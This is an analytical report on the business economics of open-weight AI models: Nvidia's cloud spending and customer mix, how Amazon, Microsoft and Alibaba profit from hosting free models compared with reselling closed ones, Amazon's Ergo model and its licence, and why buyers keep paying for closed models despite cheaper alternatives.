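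### What is the $26 billion for?

People discussing Nvidia's open models often cite a much larger figure, $26 billion over five years. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that Nvidia would spend this sum on building the models. It cited a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and said Nvidia executives had confirmed the plan to *Wired*. Other readers interpreted the sum as general cloud spending.

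The figure matches a note in the report that Nvidia filed for the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia had committed $26 billion to multi-year agreements to rent computers from cloud companies. It expected to use them for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. The note contains nothing about open models. Nvidia also wrote that the cloud companies might cancel some of the capacity or sell it to others, which would reduce what Nvidia owed.

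Nine months later the commitment was $29 billion, and Nvidia described its purpose differently. It said the rented computers were now for research and development on its open models, such as Nemotron, Cosmos and GR00T, and on its self-driving vehicle software. It did not say how much of the sum was for each.

The $26 billion was a commitment to rent computing, and the filing doesn't show that all of it was for open models. The later description makes it likely that a substantial part is. Some of the money probably also returns to Nvidia, because the cloud companies that receive the rent buy its chips.

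Even if all of it went to open models, Nvidia could easily afford it. The largest payment in the July schedule is $8 billion, for the fiscal year that begins in February 2027. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products, so about $10.7 billion of extra sales would cover that year's rent. Four quarters like the latest one would bring in $463 billion, so open models would have to raise sales by only 2.3%. Salaries, the Poolside deal and the price of Hugging Face would add to this. When a company's sales are doubling every year, outsiders couldn't detect an effect of 2 or 3% in its accounts, so the strategy could be paying for itself without their being able to tell.

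### Many buyers instead of a few

Free models could help Nvidia even if they didn't increase total computing. A buyer that orders enough chips can design its own or pay a specialist to do it. Google and Amazon already design AI chips, and the closed developer Anthropic uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. Cirrone (2026), in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, describes the acquisition as a bet on open AI as Nvidia's major customers become its competitors.

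Designing a chip has a large fixed cost, so only large buyers save money by doing it. Suppose a design costs $2 billion and saves 30% of what a company would have paid Nvidia. A closed developer that would have bought $50 billion of chips saves $15 billion, for a net gain of $13 billion. If 250 hosts of open models did the same work instead, each buying $200 million of chips, a custom design would save each host only $60 million. None would design its own chip, and Nvidia would keep the whole $50 billion in sales. Small buyers also have less power to negotiate prices.

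Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on whether demand is spreading. They divide data-centre sales between "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and a second group of smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. The table combines Nvidia's figures for the July quarters with figures from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing. The October 2025 split is calculated from the growth rate in that summary.

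| Quarter to | Hyperscale sales | Other data-centre sales | Share of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% |
| October 2025 | About $35.1 billion | About $16.1 billion | 31% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The 195% rise in sales to the second group in the year to October 2026 is limited evidence that demand is spreading, because the comparison starts from an unusually weak quarter. The group's share rose only from 41% to 45% between the two July quarters, and it slipped slightly in the latest quarter because the largest companies' purchases grew faster.

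The second group doesn't measure open-model use either. A small cloud company can rent all its chips to a closed developer, and a hyperscale company can use its chips to host open models. Some hosts of open models are growing, and Nvidia names Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as signs of where demand for computing is heading. But these hosts often rent their chips from cloud companies, so the chips they use may be counted as those companies' purchases.

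Nvidia is also protecting itself in other ways. It has invested in Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that plans to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, and Nvidia says the two companies intend to widen access to open models. In August 2026 it also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data-centre site in Ohio that will be used by OpenAI, the best-known closed developer. In exchange, the site will hold only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. The first building should open in the fiscal year 2029. Nvidia would have little reason to take on this risk if it expected open-model hosts to replace its largest customers soon.

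### Free models on other companies' chips

Nvidia also warns in its July report that open models could reduce demand for its products if people run them mainly on competitors' platforms. Any chip with enough memory can in principle run an open-weight model, but running it fast takes software written for that chip. A developer can also design a model to suit a particular chip, for example by choosing a number format that the chip handles well. In August 2025, DeepSeek said that a number format in its V3.1 model was meant for an upcoming generation of Chinese chips.

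Huawei is the best-known maker of AI chips in China, and a free model tuned for its hardware complements Huawei's chips more than Nvidia's. Nvidia sells very few data-centre chips in China. The US government licensed it to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to certain Chinese customers, but China's government restricted the purchases, and these shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter. In its forecast for the following winter, Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. More use of free models inside China therefore does little for Nvidia.

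Outside China, hosts can still run Chinese open-weight models on Nvidia's chips, which benefits Nvidia as any other free model would. But Nvidia could lose sales if Huawei starts selling chips abroad in large numbers when the most popular free models already run best on them. This risk gives Nvidia a reason to publish its own models even though DeepSeek and Alibaba already give theirs away. The Decoder sees Nvidia's Nemotron models partly as an answer to the Chinese models and partly as a way to keep developers tied to Nvidia's hardware.

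Amazon competes with Nvidia but is also a large customer. Its own AI chips are called Trainium, and customers who buy tokens through Bedrock don't choose the chip. Once Amazon's engineers have adapted an open-weight model to Trainium, they can move customers' requests to it whenever it is cheaper, without the developer's help, which they would need for another company's closed model. Open weights therefore make it easier for Amazon to replace Nvidia's chips with its own, and for other hosts to replace them with AMD's. Companies that run a model themselves are less likely to leave Nvidia, since guides such as Ergo's start from Nvidia servers.

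Small models that run on ordinary computers are a further risk to Nvidia. If a laptop summarises a document that would otherwise have gone to a data centre, the data centre needs slightly less chip time. Nvidia also makes graphics chips for personal computers, so it might sell a better one to the laptop's owner. But its sales outside data centres were $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, less than a thirteenth of its data-centre sales, so it would lose from a large shift towards people's own devices. For now, that shift is limited to easier work because small models are less capable. Agents' long tasks, which use the most tokens, still go mostly to models too large for a laptop.

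## Do cloud companies earn more when the model is free?

Cloud companies have more to lose from free models than chip makers do. They resell closed models and rent computing power to the companies that develop them, and Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in some of those companies. A free model can bring a cloud company new customers but also take sales from a more expensive product on the same platform.

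### What a cloud company keeps from each sale

When a cloud company offers another developer's closed model, it keeps a commission and charges for the computing, and the developer gets the rest. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists AI21 Labs, for instance, as the seller of its own models on Bedrock. The contracts that divide the money are usually confidential. With an open-weight model under a permissive licence, the cloud company has no developer to pay and keeps the whole price, but the price is much lower.

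In an invented example, customers spend $100 a month on a closed model through a cloud company. The developer takes $70 and the computing costs $20, which leaves the cloud company $10. The same work on an open-weight model sells for $16 and costs $12 to run, which leaves $4.

| Model | Amount of work | Customers pay | Developer gets | Computing costs | Cloud company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
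| Closed | 1 | $100 | $70 | $20 | $10 |
| Open-weight | 1 | $16 | $0 | $12 | $4 |
| Open-weight | 2.5 | $40 | $0 | $30 | $10 |
| Open-weight | 5 | $80 | $0 | $60 | $20 |

If all its customers switch to the free model, the cloud company gains only if usage grows more than 2.5-fold or the free model brings in other business. If usage grows fivefold, the company's profit doubles even though its revenue falls 20%, so a fall in revenue would not prove that free models had hurt it.

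In practice, some customers are new to the platform. Each of these brings in $4, while each one who switches from the closed model costs the company $6. The company therefore gains as long as less than 40% of its open-model work replaces its own closed-model sales.

The answer also depends on whether the company has spare chips. Each dollar of computing earns it 50 cents of profit on the closed model and 33 cents on the open one, so a cloud company with full data centres earns more by using them for the closed model. If chips are idle, extra work costs little more than electricity, so even a low-priced model is worth hosting. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon expects $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and the company will want customers for the computing it buys. But the rise in chip rents during 2026 suggests that chips were scarce.

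### Why hosts of the same model can't charge much

Suppose a host rents the eight-chip server from the earlier example for $23,360 a month, and the server can produce 10 billion tokens a month at full capacity. If the host charges $3 per million tokens, it covers its rent when the server runs at 78% of capacity.

If the server is busy only 60% of the time, the host loses money. It has already paid the rent, so filling the idle hours costs it almost nothing, and it has a strong reason to cut its price to $2.70 to attract customers from other hosts. But the other hosts' copies of the model give the same answers, so they have to match the cut or lose business. If they all match it, nobody gains customers from the others, and every host now loses money unless its server is busy at least 87% of the time. Hosts that can't manage that eventually stop renting servers. Over time the price settles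 near the costs of the hosts that run their machines most efficiently.

Large cloud companies can still earn more than specialist hosts because they have lower costs and other things to sell. They can cut costs by designing their own chips, for example. If those chips reduced the cost of running the open-weight model from $12 to $8, the cloud company's profit would double to $8, and use would have to grow only 1.25-fold to make up for lost closed-model sales. If the chips also made the closed model a third cheaper to run, and the company kept that saving as profit, use would have to grow about 2.1-fold.

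Cheaper borrowing also helps large cloud companies. Yields on some bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, rose above 15% in October 2026, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. At 15%, the first year's interest on a $450,000 server is $67,500. A company that could borrow at 5% would pay $22,500, or $3,750 less a month. Both companies would also have to write off roughly $9,400 a month for the server itself. Patience doesn't think CoreWeave is in trouble, since very large technology companies have signed contracts for most of its future business. A small host with no such contracts would probably find it harder to borrow.

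Large clouds also have an advantage with cautious customers. A bank or hospital has to check a supplier's security before sending it confidential data, and it has often already approved the cloud company that stores its files. PYMNTS's *AWS Offers OpenAI’s Models on Its Platform for the First Time* mentions that the largest clouds provide compliance, security and expertise. Many companies have also promised to spend a certain amount with one cloud over several years, and buying tokens there can help them meet that commitment. Using a specialist host requires a new contract and security review, which may not be worth the trouble to save 10% on a small bill.

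Finally, a customer who comes for a model may also pay for storage, databases and ordinary computing. In the quarter to September 2025, AWS made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on sales of $33 billion, or about 35 cents per dollar. At that margin, $17 of extra sales would make up the $6 that the cloud company loses when a customer switches models. But the extra sales offset the loss only if the free model attracted them. A company that already stores its files with Amazon doesn't store more because it switches from Claude to a cheaper model.

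### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon was already hosting other developers' free models on its Bedrock service when it released its own, Ergo. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Bedrock had more than 100 open-weight models by December 2026, and that Ergo was the first open-weight model Amazon had built from scratch. Amazon also had its own Nova models, but had not released a new version for a year. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's model and chip teams, acknowledged that customers had been asking awkward questions about this, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

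Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and is built for programming and for agents that work through long tasks. It can take in up to a million tokens at once and write up to 128,000. DeSantis said the Bedrock price of $1 and $3 per million tokens was not a promotion and would stay until Amazon found a way to lower it.

Amazon published test results for Ergo alongside those of competing models. The table shows six of the tests, with scores out of 100. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is also open-weight, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed.

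| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
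| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |

Ergo beats Kimi on Amazon's private tests but loses to it on the four public ones shown here. Amazon took the private tests from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training data. Ergo therefore can't have memorised them, but they may suit a model that Amazon's engineers built. Gupta notes that Kimi also leads on an independent index, by 47 to 38.

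Ergo matches the closed models on DeepSWE and office work but is far behind them on science and very long tasks. Long tasks use the most tokens, so the customers who spend the most on closed models through Amazon may be the slowest to switch to Ergo. That would protect Amazon's commissions but also limit demand for hosting Ergo.

On the private software tasks, Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task, while Kimi averaged $1.58 and 21.7 minutes. Amazon put Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, which implies about $14 per task for Opus. But Ergo failed on 34.6% of the tasks and Opus on 14.7%. If a person has to find and repair each failure, Opus is cheaper once that costs more than about $64 per failure, which could be less than an hour of an engineer's time. The Rundown AI advises buyers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review.

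### How Amazon protects its hosting business

Anyone can download Ergo and run it for their own purposes without paying a fee. But The Rundown AI reports that a host selling access to the model needs a separate agreement with Amazon if the host and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $20 million in any consecutive 12 months. Unlike Meta's limit for Llama, this one is low enough to include every large cloud company and probably many specialist hosts.

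Nine providers were selling Ergo within two days of its release. Depending on their agreements, some may be sharing their revenue with Amazon even when they charge less than it does. Amazon can also refuse an agreement to a large competitor. The licence therefore gives Amazon some protection from the price competition that open weights normally bring, without putting off customers who want to run the model themselves.

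Amazon's chips provide more protection. Amazon used Trainium chips for part of the later training that turned Ergo into an agent, and Bedrock runs the model on Trainium3 at more than 400 output tokens per second. A faster version, Ergo Turbo, uses Trainium3 to process the input and a second chip to generate the output. *Amazon takes aim at giants in bet on cheaper AI* (Fried, 2026) reports that Turbo reaches 2,200 tokens per second. An agent that has to write 100,000 tokens one after another needs about four minutes at the standard speed and 45 seconds with Turbo.

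Turbo was still in limited preview in December 2026, and Amazon had not announced a price. If customers will pay extra for the speed, other hosts can't undercut it simply by downloading the weights. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as doubting that Ergo would be easy to run elsewhere at first, because Amazon had optimised it for its own chips. Other providers soon offered Ergo, but that doesn't show they could match Amazon's speed or costs. Amazon also plans to use the new chip to speed up other companies' models, so the chip doesn't depend on Ergo's success.

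### Why did Amazon build it?

Amazon's explanation is that customers wanted a capable open-weight model from an American company they trusted. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that, according to DeSantis, customers were worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply. Many of the best alternatives come from China, and customers may fear that the US government will restrict them.

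Fried adds a commercial reason: Amazon can give the model away and still make money running it. Mike Gualtieri, a Forrester analyst quoted by Herrera, points out that Amazon often makes its own versions of services it already sells for others. He thinks Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game" without putting it ahead of anyone.

Customers were also moving to cheaper models before Ergo existed. *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief technology officer said so in July 2026. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, which Millward cites, 59% of senior executives said their organisation's AI spending had significantly exceeded its budget. If a customer is going to leave a closed model anyway, Amazon will lose the $10, so it is better off earning $4 from hosting than nothing.

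But Amazon could earn most of that $4 without training a model. It already hosts Chinese open-weight models on Bedrock, so a customer who picks Ergo over one of those adds little to its hosting income. The gain from building Ergo comes from customers who refuse Chinese models, from fees that other hosts may pay, and from work that runs more cheaply on Trainium. Amazon may also benefit in the longer term. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Fried that Ergo was the first product of a "production line" that Amazon had started about 11 months earlier.

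### Amazon's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

Ergo competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. In turn, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract for AWS computing by $100 billion over eight years and promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon had also committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024.

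The OpenAI expansion alone averages $12.5 billion a year. To bring in as much at the average token price for the lease summary in the first section, Amazon would have to sell about 810 trillion Ergo tokens a month, about 1.7 times what Google was processing across all its products in May 2025. One large closed developer can bring in more revenue for a cloud company than a very large amount of open-model hosting.

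Amazon's gain also depends on the value of its Anthropic shares. In October 2026, some investors thought Anthropic would be worth $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market, Patience reports. A 10% fall from $1.4 trillion would cost Amazon $1.4 billion for each 1% of Anthropic it owned. At the illustrative profit of $4 on every $16 of sales, Amazon would need $5.6 billion of open-model sales to earn back that $1.4 billion.

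Only part of this cost comes from releasing Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already free and scored higher on most public tests, so most of the damage free models can do to closed developers would have happened without Amazon. Ergo adds some pressure on prices among customers who won't use Chinese models, but it also makes Amazon less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which also rent computing from its competitors. The shares and contracts give Amazon a reason to want closed developers to prosper, but not a strong reason to hold back a model weaker than theirs.

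### Microsoft has more to lose

Microsoft also hosts open-weight models on its Azure cloud, and added DeepSeek's R1 within days of the model's release in January 2025. But its contract with OpenAI makes replacing closed models with free ones less attractive for Microsoft than for Amazon.

Under terms agreed in April 2026, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). It has non-exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 (Axios, *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon*, 2026). In the illustrative example, Microsoft would pay the developer nothing and keep $80 of the $100. If the customer switched to an open-weight model that left Microsoft $4, use would have to grow 20-fold for Microsoft to keep the same amount.

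Even when a customer buys directly from OpenAI, Microsoft may earn more than it would from hosting a free model. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, according to System Report (2026), a small news site. Microsoft would not have to supply the computing for those sales. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

Microsoft hosts free models anyway because customers who want them would otherwise go to another cloud and perhaps take their other business with them. Microsoft's advantage on OpenAI's models may also shrink, since Amazon can now sell them and the two clouds may compete on price.

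Microsoft is also preparing to rely less on OpenAI. The Next Web interprets Microsoft's in-house models as groundwork for a time when OpenAI's are one choice among many on Azure. In October 2026, Microsoft released a small model that picks a larger model to handle each request, and announced a new chip, Maia 300, which is due to start running models in 2027. Patience expects both to lower the cost of each answer.

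However, sending easy requests to an open-weight model would save Microsoft less than it would save most companies. A business that pays list prices would cut its bill from $100 to $16. Microsoft pays only for the computing behind OpenAI's models, so the cost in its own products would fall from $20 to $12.

### Alibaba has less to lose

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models directly in China, so Alibaba's cloud business has few commissions on expensive American models to lose. If a Chinese company starts using a free Qwen model on Alibaba's cloud, most of the hosting profit is new. This may help explain why Qwen was the only developer for which Jamison and Yu found a clearly positive short-term return from openness.

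Alibaba still keeps some models closed. In September 2025 it began selling access to Qwen3-Max, a large model, without publishing the weights, though it continued to publish smaller models. A business can start with a free Qwen model and later pay for the stronger one without moving to another cloud. The free models work partly as advertising for the closed one, although customers who are satisfied with a free model don't need to upgrade.

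Hosting is no more protected from competition in China than elsewhere. In May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models by 97% as Chinese companies competed for customers. Other companies can host its Apache-licensed Qwen models without the kind of agreement that Amazon requires for Ergo, so Alibaba depends more on customers preferring its cloud for other reasons.

### How much cloud revenue comes from open models?

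Cloud revenue was growing fast well before Ergo's release. The table shows the companies' results for the quarter to September 2025.

| Cloud business | Revenue | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $33.0 billion | 20% |
| Google Cloud | $15.2 billion | 34% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 39.8 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion) | 34% |
| Microsoft Azure | No separate figure | 40% |

None of these results separated revenue from open models and revenue from closed ones. Alibaba said revenue from AI-related products had more than doubled in a year, but that category includes computing for customers who train or run any model. Amazon reports similarly fast growth for its own chips, according to The Rundown AI, but that figure combines Trainium with Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, which helps run its servers. Developers of closed models are also among the biggest users of Trainium.

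Databricks, which sells data management software, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to different models. Millward reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. These token counts offer a partial view, since they cover only one company's customers.

If open-weight tokens cost 16% as much as closed ones, as in the illustrative example, 30.9% of the tokens would account for only about 7% of the spending. If that proportion held for AWS and a tenth of its revenue came from selling tokens, open-weight models would bring in about $220 million of its $33 billion in quarterly revenue. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even $660 million would be just 2% of AWS's sales, too little to see in its published results.

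## Why do many buyers still pay for closed models?

In the summer of 2025, customers of the model-routing service OpenRouter bought about four closed-model tokens for every open-weight token, although the closed tokens cost around six times as much. Companies that sell closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need buyers to keep paying that difference. Use of open-weight models has grown greatly since then, but closed models still bring in most of the money.

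### A fifth of the tokens, 4% of the money

Nagle and Yue collected daily data from OpenRouter from May to September 2025 on the tokens each model processed and the price at each host. They estimated revenue by multiplying the tokens by the lowest price on offer. They compared quality using the models' scores on four tests. GPQA contains PhD-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers 14 academic subjects, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and on LMArena people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

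Open-weight models accounted for 20.67% of the tokens on average but only 4.18% of the revenue. Their average price was 15.66% of the closed models' price. Their average score was 89.6% of the closed models' score on GPQA and between 83% and 97% of it on the other three tests.

A score that is 10% lower can mean 40% more mistakes. If a closed model answers 80 questions in 100 correctly, an open-weight model with 90% of its score answers 72, so it makes 28 mistakes instead of 20. But test scores can't be the whole explanation, because some popular closed models scored lower and were more expensive. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that open-weight models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores,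 though the result was not statistically significant in every version of the calculation.

OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. Its customers probably use open-weight models more than most buyers do, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to try different models. The data also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines and companies that buy closed models directly from the developer. Nagle and Yue think that on balance the data overstate the use of open-weight models, in which case the rest of the market used them less than OpenRouter's customers did.

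### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue then calculated how much buyers would have saved by switching whenever an open-weight model was both better and cheaper. For each week from June to August 2025, they called a closed model "dominated" if an open-weight model had a higher test score and a lower price, and they moved all of the dominated model's tokens to that alternative. Moving a million input tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen 235B, for instance, saves $1.82. They left usage of the other closed models unchanged.

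Often several open-weight models qualified. Choosing the one with the highest score would have cut total spending on OpenRouter by 57.4%, the best value for money by 70.6%, and the cheapest by 80.0%. Customers spent about $49 million over the 14 weeks, so they would have saved between $28 million and $39 million.

To extend this to the whole market, Nagle and Yue tried three ways of estimating how much all buyers spent on tokens in 2025.

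| Basis for the size of the market | Market in 2025 | Saving at 57.4% | Saving at 70.6% | Saving at 80.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Menlo Ventures | $35.1 billion | $20.1 billion | $24.8 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Google's token counts | $42.7 billion | $24.5 billion | $30.2 billion | $34.2 billion |
| OpenAI's estimated revenue from token sales | $60.4 billion | $34.7 billion | $42.6 billion | $48.3 billion |

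The preferred estimate of the saving is $24.8 billion, from a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Most of it would come out of the revenue of closed developers and the cloud companies that resell their models.

The size of the market is the weakest part of the estimate. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, estimated spending at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, and Nagle and Yue reached $35.1 billion for the year by assuming exponential growth. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo's Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that companies spent only $12.5 billion on access to models over the full year. Their total leaves out some payments to cloud and hosting providers, so the figures are not fully comparable, but 70.6% of $12.5 billion is only $8.8 billion.

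By these measures, some buyers of expensive closed models could also have made part of the saving by switching to cheaper closed ones. Nagle and Yue ran the calculation in reverse, moving users of open-weight models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The switch would have raised costs across the market by only $350 million to $1.23 billion, partly because few people used open-weight models and partly because closed developers also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

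### Why a "dominated" choice need not be a mistake

Nagle and Yue compare models only on price and test scores, and they don't claim that buyers of closed models were irrational. The tests may miss qualities that a business cares about, such as reliability, safety or style. An established supplier also offers legal recourse, which a small host may not.

Switching models costs money. Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month to send a billion input tokens to GPT-4.1, and Qwen 235B would process them for $180. If rewriting the instructions, testing the new answers and reviewing security cost $40,000, the savings would take 22 months to cover it, and by then both models would be long out of date. A company that used a hundred times as many tokens would recover the same cost in about a week. Switching costs can therefore keep many small customers with a closed model, but they don't explain the largest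 customers' choices as well, unless those customers have many applications to convert.

Other explanations involve mistakes. Some buyers haven't noticed that a better model exists. Others choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it, as managers once did with IBM. Nagle and Yue also met people who believed that using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model would send their questions to China even when it ran on their own machines. Their data can't show how much each reason matters.

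### What changed in 2026

Buyers have since moved quickly to open-weight models, at least on routers. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight, according to Mozilla. On August 3, DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in total in the week to November 22, 2026, 29 times as many as a year earlier. Much of the growth in open-weight models therefore came from new use, and closed models could lose a large part of their share and still process more tokens than before.

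Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar router called AI Gateway and publishes estimates of spending as well as token counts. The table combines figures from *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026), *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
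|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | Not reported |
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

The share of tokens passed 70% in October, according to heise online (2026). In its July figures, Vercel counts only four developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so the true open-weight share was probably a little higher. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, which ignores discounts.

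Better models and buyers' growing awareness of them probably explain more of this shift to open-weight models than a fall in their relative price does. Vercel's figures imply that an open-weight token cost about a sixth as much as a closed one in July 2026, the same ratio that Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter a year earlier. The ratio fell to about an eighth in August.

A minority of customers may be responsible for much of the open-weight use. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production in June, when these models accounted for 29% of all tokens.

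### Different models for different work

Token counts are a poor guide to who earns the most money. In July 2026, Anthropic processed 30% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and collected 65% of the spending. An average Anthropic token cost about 35 times as much as a token from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the most used model that month. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show that in one week of early December 2026, two DeepSeek Flash models processed 90.8 trillion tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 processed 9.8 trillion. If July's price ratio still held, Opus would have brought in nearly four times as much money as the two DeepSeek models together. OpenRouter's top ten also included a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

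Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how capable a model a task needs, and then choose on price among the models that are good enough. Programming was the most common use on Vercel's gateway. DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the programming tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the money spent on them. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes an app-building tool, told Gillin that using the best models for routine work was like "chartering a jet to cross the street". But Gillin reports that companies are not abandoning the leading closed models.

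The difficulty of switching seems an unlikely reason for the spending on closed models. A customer of Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code. Three in four of the busier teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July, and *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most of the gateway's traffic ran on models less than two months old. Vercel has an interest in making switching sound easy, and a careful team still has to test a new model, but customers who switch this often are not stuck with Anthropic. They evidently think its models are worth the price for some of their work.

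Buyers will also pay more for an open-weight model if it can do difficult work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the growth in spending on open-weight models in July.

### How can three companies still have 88% of the market?

People often cite a figure that seems to contradict the router rankings. Tully and colleagues used a survey of about 500 decision-makers at US companies to estimate that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total. Meta's Llama models, Mistral, Cohere and many smaller suppliers shared the rest. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* still cited the figure as current in September 2026.

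The dates explain part of the contradiction. The estimate comes from December 2025, when open-weight models accounted for only 7% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. The two measures agreed reasonably well then, but the survey doesn't cover 2026.

The figures also describe different customers. Large companies mostly buy under direct contracts with a developer or a cloud company, and these purchases don't appear in a router's rankings. In a hypothetical example, buyers use 1,000 units of tokens, only 100 of them through routers, and an open-weight token costs a sixth as much as a closed one.

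| How buyers get the model | Tokens | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through routers | 100 | 56% | 17.5% |
| Under direct contracts | 900 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 10.1% | 1.8% |

Open-weight models process most of the routers' tokens in this example, yet closed models take 98% of all the money.

Customers with direct contracts also seem to switch less. In an earlier Menlo survey from mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing (National Law Review, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*). Some large companies have since started moving to open-weight models, whose share of tokens on Databricks' gateway quadrupled in four months (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

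Payment data show a slower change. Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, found that 6.1% of its customers that spend on AI paid for a platform hosting open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* reports that 34.4% of businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% paid OpenAI. The 6.1% probably misses companies that use open-weight models through an existing account with Amazon or Microsoft.

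None of the market-share estimates is very reliable. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) points out, and has also invested in OpenRouter. A survey by another venture-capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure. The two firms disagree about which closed developer is ahead, but in both surveys closed developers receive most of the spending.

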